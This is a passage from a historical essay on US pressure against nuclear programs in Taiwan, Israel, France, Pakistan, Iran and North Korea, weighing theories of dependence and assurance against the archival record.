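Secretary of State Cyrus Vance responded with a letter to Chiang, by now president, that made the clearest threat in the published records. In the letter, included in the State Department's *Follow-up to Nuclear Team Visit* (1978), Vance wrote that the laser work had raised doubts about whether the United States could support a pending export license for Taiwan's next power reactors. He warned that the consequences of another such case would be "drastic", and that Washington would have to consider ending nuclear exports altogether. The new US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 made the threat more credible.

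Vance also gave Chiang a way to comply without admitting guilt. He accepted that the laser work was not a deliberate attempt to get around the 1977 agreement and hoped that nuclear cooperation would continue. Unger had never seen Chiang so annoyed. Chiang complained that the United States treated Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate", but within a week he assured Vance that his government was doing no research on enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water production.

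American officials still disagreed about what Taiwan was doing. A State Department briefing at about this time reported no evidence of a weapons development program, but the US embassy concluded that year that Taiwan was keeping the weapons option open, according to the National Security Archive.

### Leverage without an alliance

Three months after Vance wrote of his deep interest in Taiwan's security, Carter announced that the United States would recognize Beijing instead of Taipei. According to Nautilus Institute's *1978 CINCPAC China Assessment* (2000), American forces were to leave Taiwan by the end of April 1979, and the defense treaty would end on 1 January 1980. If American leverage had rested mainly on the threat to abandon Taiwan, it should have collapsed, because Washington had just carried out much of that threat even though Taiwan was complying.

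Some people in Taipei drew this conclusion. At a defense symposium around the turn of the year, a senior official argued for developing nuclear weapons because "we need not keep the promise strictly and suffer". Others at the meeting opposed him. In May 1979 an American inspection team found INER's staff "highly cooperative".

Taiwan still had much to lose. Its six power reactors, all of American design, entered service between 1978 and 1985, and by 1985 they generated about half of its electricity. The United States was the main supplier of their enriched uranium. It also bought about two-fifths of Taiwan's exports in the late 1970s and nearly half in the mid-1980s, and sold Taiwan about $800 million of arms in 1983. Taiwan had little to withhold in return, since TSMC, the chipmaker American technology companies now rely on, was founded only in 1987.

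The end of the treaty may have made US arms sales more important to Taiwan, because it no longer had a formal promise of American troops and few other countries would sell it weapons. President Ronald Reagan gave Taiwan some assurance that the sales would continue. In a secret memo of August 1982, quoted in the Global Taiwan Institute's *Fortnightly Review* (2019), he made any reduction in them depend "absolutely" on China's commitment to a peaceful solution.

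Diplomatic isolation also gave Washington influence over Taiwan's other possible nuclear suppliers. After Beijing took China's seat at the United Nations in 1971, the IAEA's governing board would not approve new inspection agreements with Taipei. Inspections of American-supplied equipment continued under an existing agreement among Taiwan, the United States and the agency. When West German companies wanted to join Taiwan's reactor projects in 1980, the West German government asked to put their exports under this agreement. American officials drafted terms that gave Washington a veto over each addition and extended Taiwan's secret promises to the German equipment.

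Taiwan therefore fits Lanoszka's emphasis on economic and technological dependence better than Gerzhoy's on military protection. But Taipei still hoped for American help in a war, and the arms sales helped sustain that hope, so the case does not fully separate the two explanations.

### The informant and the second shutdown

The 1977 settlement left the research reactor running. The two governments then discussed how to convert it to a less dangerous fuel and ship its spent fuel to the United States. The State Department's *Chronology of TRR Conversion/Spent Fuel Return Program* lists five years of studies and meetings before a written understanding in June 1982.

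Even then, that understanding settled the costs only for fuel from Canada. By March 1986, about 2,000 spent rods were in storage and the reactor was adding 180 a year (Negroponte 1986, *Taiwan Research Reactor TRR Spent Fuel*). Moving them all would cost around $100 million, and the parties had not agreed on who would pay for most of it. Taiwan therefore kept a growing stock of plutonium that it could use if it built another reprocessing plant.

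It began building one in 1987. The United States learned of the project from Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, INER's deputy director and a CIA informant. Chang later said he had feared that "ambitious politicians might use nuclear weapons" (Taipei Times, 2017). He also described plans to carry small nuclear weapons in the extra fuel tanks of Taiwanese fighter jets (Lo and Chung, *Defector reveals mini-nuke project against China*).

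It is unclear how close Taiwan was to a bomb. Cheung, in *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*, cites experts who think the program was near completion, but Burr notes that Taiwan had not yet separated any plutonium in the new facility. Taiwan could have made considerable progress on a weapon design and still lacked the material for it. The Diplomat's *Taiwan's 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability* (2019) describes the goal as being able to build a device within a few months of deciding to, before Beijing or Washington could intervene.

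The CIA took Chang out of Taiwan in January 1988, partly because his information was so specific that Taiwanese investigators could have identified him. Chiang Ching-kuo died the same month, and Lee Teng-hui, a civilian, became president. American officials visited INER and found the new facility, a shielded room for handling highly radioactive material. They insisted that Taiwan dismantle the room and shut down the research reactor, and that Lee sign another pledge to renounce nuclear weapons work.

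The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reported that Taiwan had stopped building the plant and closed the reactor by late March. The titles of American documents in the National Archives' *ISCAP Decisions Table 2014* (2014) show officials arranging to ship the reactor's heavy water to the United States in May and June, and visits to the Chungshan institute in October. The second shutdown was harder to reverse than the first because the reactor could not run without heavy water.

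The succession may have helped, because Lee had been in office only a few weeks and had little reason to defend a secret military project against Taiwan's main arms supplier. An older, more secure leader might have bargained longer, as Chiang had, though Chiang also gave way each time.

### Did Taipei misjudge Washington?

The early record partly supports Miller's view that Taiwan underestimated the chance of American punishment. The State Department would not block the Siemens reactor in 1967, and in 1972 American officials told Taipei mainly that reprocessing was uneconomic and hard to inspect. In 1973 the department's Taiwan desk officer worried that Taipei was not taking the protests seriously. Taiwan made much larger concessions in 1977, when the demands became specific and Chiang had to answer them himself.

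But in 1967 Wu had already warned Chiang Kai-shek about a confrontation with the United States, and in 1973 American officials explicitly warned that nuclear cooperation was at risk. Taiwan kept looking for a plant after both warnings. Burr's documents are mostly American, so they cannot show whether Taiwan thought the threats were empty or, as Macdonald suggests, believed them and continued anyway.

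Miller's explanation is least convincing for 1987. By then Taipei had received Vance's letter and had given way in three successive years, so it almost certainly expected Washington to react to a secret reprocessing plant. It more likely thought Washington would not find out.

The chance of punishment, p in the earlier illustration, is the chance that Washington discovers a program multiplied by the chance that it then punishes the state responsible. Suppose Taipei put the chance of discovery at only 0.3 and the chance of punishment after discovery at 0.9. Then p is 0.27, and a state that would lose 10 if punished expects to lose 2.7. That is less than the 4 the bomb is worth to it, so it starts the program even though it takes the American threat very seriously.

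Chang's spying could not change this calculation while it remained secret, so it allowed Washington to stop the program but not to deter it. In 1976 and 1977, too, the United States could act only because embassies, inspectors and visiting American scientists had found out what INER was doing. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed* notes that joint work on permitted nuclear projects let the Americans keep track of Taiwanese scientists. If Washington had carried out Vance's threat to end all nuclear exports, it would have lost some of this access.

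This pressure did not make Taiwan safer from China. Nixon's visit to Beijing in 1972, the removal of American nuclear weapons from the island in 1974 and the end of the defense treaty all gave Taipei more reason to want a bomb. Even in 1977, when Taiwan was cooperating fully, the US embassy warned that the island's "underlying security fears" would continue to give some officials an argument for building one.

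## Israel: from Kennedy's letters to the Nixon–Meir understanding, 1960 to 1969

Israel assembled its first nuclear devices in 1967, although American scientists had been visiting its reactor about once a year to check that its purpose was peaceful. Unlike South Korea and Taiwan, Israel had no defense treaty with the United States, and in the early 1960s it bought most of its heavy weapons elsewhere. By the end of 1968, when it was coming to rely on the United States for almost all of them, it could already make a bomb.

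### A reactor from France

Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion began a secret study of nuclear explosives in 1955. In 1956, Israel asked the United States for heavy water and help with a reactor, but dropped the request when Washington insisted on strict safeguards, according to *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Cohen and Burr, 2015). Avner Cohen, a historian of the Israeli program, and Burr have published many of the American records on it.

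France was less demanding, and in October 1957 it agreed to supply a large plutonium-producing reactor near Dimona. Norway sold Israel 20 tons of heavy water for the reactor in 1959. The French company Saint-Gobain, which later negotiated with South Korea and Taiwan, provided a reprocessing plant under a separate deal. According to the Jewish Virtual Library, the company kept working on the plant after President Charles de Gaulle officially ended his government's involvement in 1960. The United States supplied only a small research reactor at another site, so it had no important nuclear supplies to withhold.

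American diplomats first heard of the French reactor in the summer of 1960, from an employee of the company that had installed the small reactor. That September the US ambassador, Ogden Reid, flew near Dimona in a helicopter and asked about the construction site below. His host, a finance ministry official named Addy Cohen, told him it was a textile plant. Cohen later said he had made this up on the spot.

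By 8 December US intelligence had concluded that "plutonium production for weapons is at least one major purpose" of the Dimona project. A report from 2 December said that Dimona would include a reprocessing plant. Cohen and Burr (2025), in *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb*, call it a mystery that this finding disappeared from later estimates, which treated the plant as a decision Israel had yet to make. Ben-Gurion told parliament on 21 December that Dimona was a research reactor for industry, agriculture, health and science.

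President Dwight Eisenhower's administration considered withholding economic aid but apparently did not do so. It had only weeks left in office, and Israel had strong support in the United States. American money may have helped pay for the reactor. When Secretary of State Christian Herter asked the French foreign minister, Maurice Couve de Murville, how Israel was financing it, Couve said he assumed the money came from the United States.

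Cohen and Burr think the project might not have survived if Washington had discovered it a year or two earlier and pressed the French and Norwegians to stop. Similar pressure on suppliers later worked against South Korea and Taiwan. But the French government of 1957 would have been harder to persuade, because it had fought alongside Israel at Suez the year before and was developing its own bomb.

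### Kennedy's letters of 1963

President John F. Kennedy thought Dimona needed regular inspection. American scientists had toured it in May 1961 and again, for only about 45 minutes, in September 1962. In January 1963 US intelligence estimated that the reactor could soon produce enough plutonium for one or two weapons a year.

On 2 April the American ambassador, Walworth Barbour, asked Ben-Gurion to accept two visits a year, with access to the whole site. The interval mattered because, as State Department scientists explained, an operator doing research would change the reactor's fuel about every two years, but one seeking as much weapons-grade plutonium as possible would change it about every six months. The request had no legal basis. The National Security Archive's *The Kennedy/Ben Gurion/Eshkol Nuclear Exchange* points out that the United States had not helped to build Dimona and that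 Israel had broken no agreement.

Ben-Gurion avoided answering. After Egypt, Syria and Iraq announced a military union to liberate Palestine, he wrote to Kennedy about the danger of another Holocaust and asked for a security guarantee, first from both superpowers and then from the United States alone. Kennedy refused because an open guarantee would damage American relations with the Arab states.

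In mid-May Kennedy raised Dimona again, writing that American support for Israel would be "seriously jeopardized in the public opinion of this country" if Washington could not get reliable information about Israel's nuclear work. Ben-Gurion offered visits like the earlier ones, but not until the reactor started up around the beginning of 1964. In a letter dated 15 June, Kennedy asked for a visit that summer, another in June 1964, and one every six months after that. Ben-Gurion resigned before Barbour could deliver the letter. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy's pressure contributed to the resignation.

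Barbour delivered almost the same letter to the new prime minister, Levi Eshkol, on 5 July. Eshkol was surprised by the warning and said that Israel "would do what it had to do for its national security". Barbour told him the warning was merely "factual", since critics of the relationship could cause trouble. He presented the threat as a prediction, as American officials later did in Seoul. Eshkol also asked how Washington would react if Israel offered to consult it before starting a weapons program at some distant date. Barbour said he had no idea.

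Israeli officials disagreed about how to respond. Shimon Peres, the deputy defense minister who had negotiated the French deal, thought that a country with no part in building Dimona had no right to inspect it. Avraham Harman, the ambassador in Washington, wanted to satisfy the United States because it was a valuable friend. Eshkol took more than six weeks to answer. On 19 August he accepted a visit late that year and said he was confident that the two sides could agree on later ones, but he did not commit to two a year. Under Secretary of State George Ball suggested replying as though he had, and Kennedy thanked Eshkol without mentioning the missing commitment.

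These letters, which the National Security Archive published in full in 2019, contain a clear threat but little assurance. Kennedy had privately told Foreign Minister Golda Meir in December 1962 that the United States would support Israel if it were invaded, but he refused to turn this into a formal guarantee. His adviser Robert Komer thought Israel would go ahead with its nuclear program unless it got such a guarantee, and he backed a State Department plan to offer security assurances in return for a freeze on nuclear weapons and missiles.

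Kennedy never offered Israel that bargain, so the case does not test Gerzhoy's claim that threats work when paired with an assurance. Even a guarantee might not have been enough. The CIA reported that Ben-Gurion believed no guarantee or alliance could protect Israel without "adequate independent strength".

### How the visits missed the weapons work

The first visit under the new arrangement took place in January 1964 and lasted about 11 hours. The American team found no reprocessing plant and concluded that Israel would need two or three years to make a bomb once it decided to. The Israelis showed the team an empty space, about 50 feet square, where they said they had planned to build a small pilot plant.

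The real plant was underground, six stories deep and still under construction. Cohen and Burr (2021) report in *How Israel Built a Nuclear Program Right Under the Americans' Noses* that Eshkol told senior ministers in September 1963 how much he feared the visiting scientists would find the plant.

In autumn 1964 Eshkol asked to postpone the next visit until after Israel's election in November 1965, because a leak could hurt him politically. American analysts calculated that in two years without a visit the reactor could produce 6 to 12 kilograms of plutonium, enough for up to two test devices. President Lyndon Johnson insisted that the next visit take place before the election but agreed to delay the following one until after it.

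This time the State Department wanted the team to spend two days at Dimona, read the operating records, take its own measurements and check what had happened to any plutonium. Eshkol refused, saying that the Americans were guests, not inspectors, and Washington accepted this. On 30 January 1965 the team spent ten hours at the site, and the Israelis ended the visit before it could see inside every building. The team still reported "no near-term possibility of a weapons development program".

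Dimona's staff prepared for weeks before each visit. The journalist Seymour Hersh, citing anonymous Israeli sources, wrote that they even built a fake control room. The cover story was more convincing because part of it was true. The 1965 team heard that work at Dimona had slowed because Israel was considering an American-backed nuclear power and desalination plant. Work had slowed, except on the reprocessing plant, which Israel completed that year.

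In 1966 the US team that visited Dimona acknowledged a "bare possibility" that the reactor had produced about three kilograms of plutonium since the previous visit. Early the next year, Israeli sources told the US embassy that a reprocessing plant at Dimona was finished or nearly so, and that Israel could have a bomb within six to eight weeks. State Department analysts found some of these claims plausible and asked the next team to investigate. In April 1967 that team reported that no reprocessing plant existed or was under construction. About a month later, as war with its neighbors approached, Israel secretly assembled two or three nuclear devices.

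The visits failed partly because American leverage was weak. The United States could see only what Eshkol allowed, whereas in Taiwan it could demand access to INER because it supplied the island's reactors and fuel. Cohen and Burr argue that Johnson had considerable political leverage he did not use, and that the stricter rules might have exposed the deception. The weak visits may also have been worse than no visits, because each reassuring report made it easier for Washington to put off a confrontation.

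### The Phantom jets

Israel's main arms suppliers in the early 1960s were France, which sold it warplanes, and Britain, which sold it tanks. The historian Jeremy Salt describes how the United States began secretly sending Israel tanks through West Germany and Italy in 1964, then supplied it openly after the press exposed the arrangement. Johnson attached conditions to the tanks, including a renewed Israeli commitment not to build nuclear weapons. In practice, Israel promised in 1965 not to be the first country to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. Peres had already used this wording in April 1963, when Kennedy unexpectedly questioned him at the White House.

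De Gaulle imposed an arms embargo around the start of the June 1967 war, and Israel then turned to the United States for 50 F-4 Phantom fighter-bombers. The Pentagon official in charge of the negotiations, Paul Warnke, saw an opportunity. Warnke's *Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of Defense for International Security Affairs (Warnke)*, from October 1968, observes that the sale would make the United States "virtually Israel's only major source of arms supply". He wanted Israel to meet four conditions before it got the jets:

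- not test or deploy its strategic missiles without American knowledge or consent
- not make or acquire strategic missiles or nuclear weapons without the same
- allow inspections of specified sites every six months
- sign and ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Israel's ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, rejected the conditions. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he said Israel had not come "to mortgage the sovereignty of the State of Israel, not even for 50 Phantoms". Warnke replied that the contract would let the United States cancel the sale in "unusual and compelling circumstances", and said he thought a nuclear weapons program would qualify.

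Johnson then told Warnke to back off. The sale went through in November without an Israeli signature on the treaty, though the United States kept its right to cancel before delivery. The two governments could not agree on what "introduce" meant. Warnke took it to mean having all the physical parts of a weapon, while Rabin said that in his personal view it meant testing a weapon or publicly acknowledging it.

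### Nixon's decision

President Richard Nixon was in a strong position when he took office in January 1969 because he could still stop delivery of the jets. Burr and Cohen (2014) show that many of his senior officials wanted him to use the jets as leverage. In February Warnke urged the new defense secretary, Melvin Laird, to make a "serious, concerted, and sustained effort" to stop Israel's nuclear and missile work. State Department officials preferred to begin with persuasion and get tougher if Israel did not respond, while the Pentagon wanted to press harder from the start. In July Laird's deputy, David Packard, warned that without pressure the United States would be joining "a conspiracy with Israel".

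The officials agreed to first ask Rabin for assurances without mentioning the Phantoms. If he stalled, they would tell him that the United States might not be able to keep meeting Israel's requests for arms.

Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, still thought in July that the jets could provide leverage. But according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nixon White House opposed Israeli nuclear efforts*, withholding them would bring "enormous political pressure" in the United States and force the White House to explain why. That would make the Israeli program public, and publicity worried Kissinger almost as much as the program itself. He feared that the Soviet Union might respond by giving nuclear weapons to the Arab states. In *Memorandum from Henry Kissinger to President Nixon, 'Israeli Nuclear Program'* (Kissinger, 1969), he concluded that since Israel might already have a bomb,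 Washington might at most be able to persuade it to keep its weapons secret. It is unclear whether Nixon read the memo.

Nixon approved the first step but would not use the Phantoms as leverage. On 29 July Under Secretary of State Elliot Richardson asked Rabin about the Non-Proliferation Treaty and sought an assurance that not introducing nuclear weapons meant not possessing them. Rabin put him off, expecting Nixon and Meir, by then prime minister, to deal with the matter directly. Rabin did not deliver Israel's answers until 15 October, according to the State Department's *Israel's Nuclear Program* (1969).

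By then Nixon and Meir had met alone at the White House, on 26 September 1969. Neither country's national archives appear to contain a record of what they agreed. The National Security Archive (2006) infers from later documents that Meir promised Israel would neither test a nuclear weapon nor declare that it had one, and that Nixon accepted this. Consistent with that account, the US visits to Dimona ended, and in February 1970 Rabin told Kissinger that Israel would not sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

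### Why the pressure failed

Israel's dependence on the United States grew as its program advanced.

| Date | Main arms suppliers | State of the nuclear program |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | France and Britain | Reactor under construction |
| 1963 | France and Britain, with American antiaircraft missiles under discussion | Reactor near start-up, reprocessing plant under construction |
| 1965 | United States now selling openly as well | Reprocessing plant complete |
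| Late 1968 | United States almost alone | Devices already assembled |

Israel's low dependence on the United States is a good explanation for the limited effect of Kennedy's pressure in 1963. The relationship he threatened included American aid and private donations but no alliance, few weapons and no important nuclear supplies. He also never said exactly what he would withhold. Still, Eshkol took the threat seriously enough to admit American visitors to Dimona against the wishes of some colleagues.

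In 1969 Israel needed the Phantoms badly and could hardly have found a substitute, so low dependence does not explain the outcome. In terms of the earlier illustration, Israel's possible loss, D, was now large, but the chance of punishment, p, was close to zero because Nixon did not want to punish Israel. His decision shows that a partner's dependence is of little use to a president who is unwilling to exploit it, but not that pressure would have failed.

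Domestic politics helps explain this reluctance. In the South Korean case, Congress made the threat more believable by holding up a loan, whereas a president who withheld arms from Israel would have faced a fight at home. Kennedy was under similar pressure, and by May 1963 his aide Myer Feldman was approving every State Department telegram about Israel that had domestic implications. But Kennedy sent his toughest letters in the weeks that followed, so domestic politics made coercion politically harder without ruling it out.

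Washington had other aims in the region. Kennedy withheld a security guarantee from Israel because he wanted to protect relations with the Arab states. In September 1969 Kissinger told Nixon that the United States would probably have to press Israel less on the nuclear issue if it wanted Israel to give up captured territory for a peace settlement.

The program's progress made all these problems worse. By 1969 Israel would have had to give up a working reprocessing plant and probably finished weapons, which it regarded as its last defense against destruction, whereas Park Chung-hee had only to cancel a contract for a plant that had not been built. Packard and Laird thought pressure was still worth trying, but it would have had to be much stronger than anything Kennedy threatened.

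### What Washington settled for

*Keeping the Bombs in the Basement* (Rabinowitz and Miller 2015) finds that the United States tried to stop Israel, Pakistan and South Africa from getting the bomb and, when that failed, tried to prevent further steps such as testing. This contradicts the common view that it did little to stop them. Kennedy's letters and Warnke's conditions support the first finding, and the Nixon–Meir understanding supports the second.

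It is harder to say how much American leverage contributed to Israel's restraint. Rabin had already told Warnke in November 1968 that a test or a public acknowledgment would count as introducing nuclear weapons, so Meir seems to have promised roughly what Israel had offered a year earlier. Secrecy also suited Israel because it avoided a confrontation with Washington and left Israel's enemies uncertain. Ben-Gurion had told Barbour in 1963 that Israel was better off with its neighbors worried than reassured.

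The understanding still had some value for the United States. Warnke had feared that Arab governments would ask for Soviet nuclear missiles if they learned of an Israeli bomb, and they had less reason to ask while Israel kept quiet. Washington could also expect to notice a test or a declaration, whereas verifying that Israel had no weapons would have required inspections that Israel had refused. A partner is more likely to accept such a limited demand because it can comply and keep its weapons.

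The Nixon–Meir understanding damaged American credibility. Kissinger recognized in his memo that accepting a secret Israeli bomb while opposing the spread of nuclear weapons would leave "an indefensible record". He also saw that Israel could reveal its weapons indirectly without breaking its promise. In 1986 the whistleblower Mordechai Vanunu revealed Dimona's secrets to the *Sunday Times* in London. Israel still neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons.

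## France, Pakistan, Iran and North Korea: pressure that failed

Nixon had leverage over Israel but would not use it. American pressure on France, Pakistan, Iran and North Korea failed for other reasons. France was an ally that could make its own plutonium. Pakistan took billions of dollars in American aid while it enriched uranium. Only North Korea and post-1979 Iran were isolated adversaries, so isolation cannot explain all four failures.

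### France: an ally with its own industry

France exploded its first nuclear device in the Algerian Sahara in February 1960. The CIA had predicted in a May 1957 memo that France would start producing weapons "within the next year or so" and that West Germany would almost certainly follow (quoted by Fuhrmann in the roundtable by Saunders and colleagues).

President Dwight Eisenhower did little to stop France from building nuclear weapons. He thought more countries would get the bomb whatever he did, and that Americans were "sticking our heads in the sand" when they talked about keeping their nuclear secrets. US law stopped him from giving France weapon designs, but French scientists could work without them. President John F. Kennedy tried to persuade France to give up its weapons. When that failed, he offered missiles for the French nuclear force if France would join the Multilateral Force,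 the proposed NATO fleet. Charles de Gaulle turned him down in January 1963.

Kennedy relied on offers because he had little to withhold. American aid had helped rebuild France after 1945, but by the late 1950s France no longer needed it. France had its own reactors and reprocessing plant, and was selling both technologies to Israel before it had tested a bomb.

The United States could not easily withdraw its protection either. Its divisions in West Germany stood between France and the Soviet army, so Washington could hardly defend the Germans without defending the French. Dulles had threatened in 1953 to reconsider the American commitment, but the troops stayed after France defied him. In 1966 de Gaulle took France out of NATO's military command and told American forces to leave the country, so he evidently did not fear losing them.

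France in the 1950s shows how much counts of troops, trade and aid can overstate a country's dependence. French leaders had little to lose by pursuing nuclear weapons. They also had little reason to expect penalties, since Washington was not yet punishing countries for nuclear programs, so France is an imperfect test of Miller's theory.

### Pakistan: aid cut off, restored and cut off again

Pakistan started its program in the early 1970s, after India had helped the country's eastern half break away as Bangladesh. India's 1974 nuclear test made the program more urgent. Pakistan first tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France. The United States suspended aid in 1977, and France backed out of the sale the next year. But Pakistan had another way to build a bomb, because the metallurgist A. Q. Khan had brought centrifuge designs home from a job in the Netherlands.

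In April 1979 President Jimmy Carter's administration cut off aid to Pakistan over its enrichment work. The Symington Amendment, which Congress passed in 1976, required the cutoff for countries that imported enrichment equipment without accepting inspections of all their nuclear sites. But Pakistan stood to lose only tens of millions of dollars a year in development aid, which mattered little compared with its fear of India.

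Soviet forces invaded neighboring Afghanistan that December, and Washington now needed Pakistan as a route for arms to the Afghan resistance. Carter offered $400 million in aid, which Pakistan's military ruler, Mohammad Zia-ul-Haq, dismissed as "peanuts". In 1981 President Ronald Reagan offered $3.2 billion over six years and agreed to sell Pakistan 40 F-16 fighters. Congress waived the Symington Amendment. A second six-year package, worth about $4 billion, followed in 1987.

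The United States had much more potential leverage over Pakistan in the 1980s than in 1979, because aid now averaged more than $500 million a year. But there was also reverse dependence, where the protector relies on something the protected state supplies. Washington had no good substitute for Pakistani territory, and Zia knew it. In 1984 Reagan asked him to keep uranium enrichment at or below 5 percent. Pakistan went well past that level, and the aid continued.

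In 1985 Congress tried to limit Pakistan's nuclear program with the Pressler Amendment, which required the president to certify each year, before Pakistan could receive aid, that it did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Some senators had wanted him to certify that Pakistan was not developing one either, which would probably have ended the aid at once. Under the weaker condition, Pakistan could prepare everything for a bomb and keep receiving aid as long as the president could say that it had none. Zia said in 1987 that Pakistan could build a bomb whenever it wished, and the certifications continued until 1989.

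In October 1990, twenty months after the last Soviet troops left Afghanistan, President George H. W. Bush declined to certify that Pakistan did not have a nuclear device. The United States stopped more than $500 million a year in aid and held back 28 F-16s, for which Pakistan eventually paid over $600 million. The loss was serious, but to end the penalty Pakistan now had to give up a capability it already had, and the United States no longer seemed to need Pakistan. Pakistan kept its weapons program and tested bombs in May 1998, two weeks after India did.

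Miller and Jayita Sarkar disagree about whether the waivers showed a lack of commitment to nonproliferation. According to Sarkar's review, Miller argues that they did not, because Washington needed them to win the proxy war against the Soviet Union. Sarkar replies that a policy which always gives way to other interests is a case-by-case policy, whatever officials intend. Her argument is stronger as an explanation of what Pakistan did than as a criticism of Reagan's choice. Zia had to judge only whether the money would stop, while Reagan might have lost the route into Afghanistan by cutting off aid and still not stopped the bomb.

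### Iran as a client and as an enemy

Iran has been both an American partner and an isolated adversary. The United States supplied Iran's first research reactor in 1967, according to ABC News' *A history of Iran's nuclear program and tensions with the US* (2026). Shah Mohammad Reza Pahlavi also relied on American weapons. He wanted a large nuclear industry and resisted an American veto over reprocessing, but by 1978 his negotiators had accepted a draft agreement that required US consent to reprocess American-supplied fuel.

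Washington's leverage over the shah looks like a weaker version of the leverage it had in Seoul, because he had oil money and French and West German companies were eager to sell him reactors. His nuclear agreement with Washington never took effect because the 1979 revolution overthrew him.

The new government was hostile to the United States, and students held American diplomats hostage for 444 days. The nuclear program was dormant for a time. Washington cut its economic ties with Iran over the following years and banned nearly all trade in 1995, so it had little left to threaten to cut off when Iran's nuclear work revived. Macdonald's review cites Iran as an example of how ineffective unilateral American sanctions can be against a state outside the US sphere of influence.

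In August 2002 Western intelligence services and an Iranian opposition group revealed a secret enrichment facility at Natanz. Iran suspended enrichment in October 2003, during talks with Britain, France and Germany, and announced in February 2006 that it would resume. Iran has always insisted that its program is peaceful, but the IAEA and Western governments say Iran had an organized weapons program until 2003.

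The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran in December 2006 and tightened them over the next four years. The most damaging measures came in 2012, when the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil and the United States threatened to shut foreign banks out of its financial system if they handled Iran's oil payments. Iran's oil exports roughly halved. Iran hardly traded with the United States, but its customers did, and their banks needed dollars, so Washington could use their dependence to put pressure on Iran.

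### The 2015 deal

American and Iranian officials began meeting secretly in Oman in July 2012. Three years later Iran reached an agreement with the United States and five other powers. Under the deal, Iran could enrich uranium only to 3.67 percent, a level suitable for reactor fuel, and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. Iran removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges and accepted close inspection. American officials estimated that it would need about a year to make enough material for a bomb, up from two or three months. In return, the UN, the European Union and the United States lifted their nuclear sanctions.

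Iran is the hardest case to reconcile with the claim that pressure does not move adversaries. It had been an enemy of the United States for 36 years and had spent heavily on its nuclear program, yet it gave up most of its enriched uranium and let inspectors monitor the rest.

Miller replies that although Iran did not depend on the United States, it depended on the wider world economy, so sanctions could hurt it once other countries joined in. In the roundtable he also acknowledges that inducements were important. One was that the United States accepted continued uranium enrichment in Iran, which it had long opposed. Iran limited its program but did not renounce it, so it conceded less than Taiwan did in 1977.

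This reply preserves the theory by redefining dependence so that it rests less on a state's ties to Washington than on the total loss that Washington and its partners can impose. It also undermines most of the broader claim about isolated adversaries, because an adversary that sells oil to many countries is not isolated in the relevant sense.

A second possible reply is that the deal did not last, but the United States was the first to leave it. President Donald Trump withdrew in May 2018, promising better terms that would also cover Iran's missiles and its support for regional militias. Iran waited a year before announcing that it would begin backing away from the limits. In April 2021, five days after an attack on Natanz that Israel probably carried out, Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade.

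American sanctions after 2018 cut Iran's oil exports at least as deeply as the 2012 sanctions had, yet Iran expanded its nuclear program. Before 2015, Iran could end the damage by accepting limits on the program. By 2018 it had accepted them and Washington punished it anyway, so the chance of being punished despite complying (q in the earlier illustration) had become very high. The two periods also differ in that European governments opposed Trump's withdrawal from the nuclear deal, and his demands went far beyond the nuclear program. Still, the comparison is good evidence that heavy losses do not produce compliance without a believable assurance that a state that complies will not be punished.

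### Strikes, war and the missing uranium

The United States and Israel then bombed Iran for 12 days in June 2025, destroying or badly damaging its known enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had told the IAEA about another plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June, and inspectors had planned to visit it the next day, the day the bombing began. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

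A second war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli attacks that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and US bases, and tightened its hold on the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for the world's oil. The two sides reached a ceasefire on 8 April and signed a memorandum on 18 June, according to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026). US officials who read the draft to journalists said that Iran would at least have to dilute its enriched uranium, while Washington would waive sanctions without permanently ending them, according to Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). A waiver is easy to reverse, so the memorandum offered a weaker assurance than the 2015 deal, which itself lasted less than three years.

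The memorandum set a 60-day deadline for a final agreement. When it expired on 17 August, there was no sign that detailed nuclear talks had begun, according to WTOP News' *The 60-day deadline for an Iran peace deal is expiring* (2026). Negotiators had concentrated on reopening the strait and lifting an American blockade. In October, Al-Monitor's *US enrichment stance unclear as Vance urges 'meaningful' Iran cuts* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether Washington still insisted on zero enrichment. Iran refuses to send its enriched uranium abroad under any deal, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. In early December its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said Iran was willing to talk but did not trust the United States, which would first have to meet seven Iranian demands or take steps to build confidence.

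Nobody outside Iran can say how much of the program survives. The Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reported on 13 November that the IAEA had inspected only one site since the June 2025 war, the Bushehr power plant. Iran says it cannot discuss wider inspections while Trump threatens to attack its nuclear facilities. The agency's last estimate, which dates from 13 June 2025, was 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, has said that could be enough for as many as ten bombs. The IAEA cannot establish the stockpile's current size, composition or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026).

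The bombing set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium far more abruptly than sanctions had. It also ended most of the monitoring that would show whether Iran was rebuilding, and gave Iran a stronger reason to want a bomb.

### North Korea: sheltered by China

North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006. Miller and Narang (2018), in *North Korea Defied the Theoretical Odds*, explain why few scholars had expected the country to acquire the bomb. It was poor, it faced the threat of American attack, and its kind of dictatorship tends to manage complicated projects badly. About 30 states have started nuclear weapons programs and ten have acquired the bomb. Most theories implied that North Korea was likely to fail.

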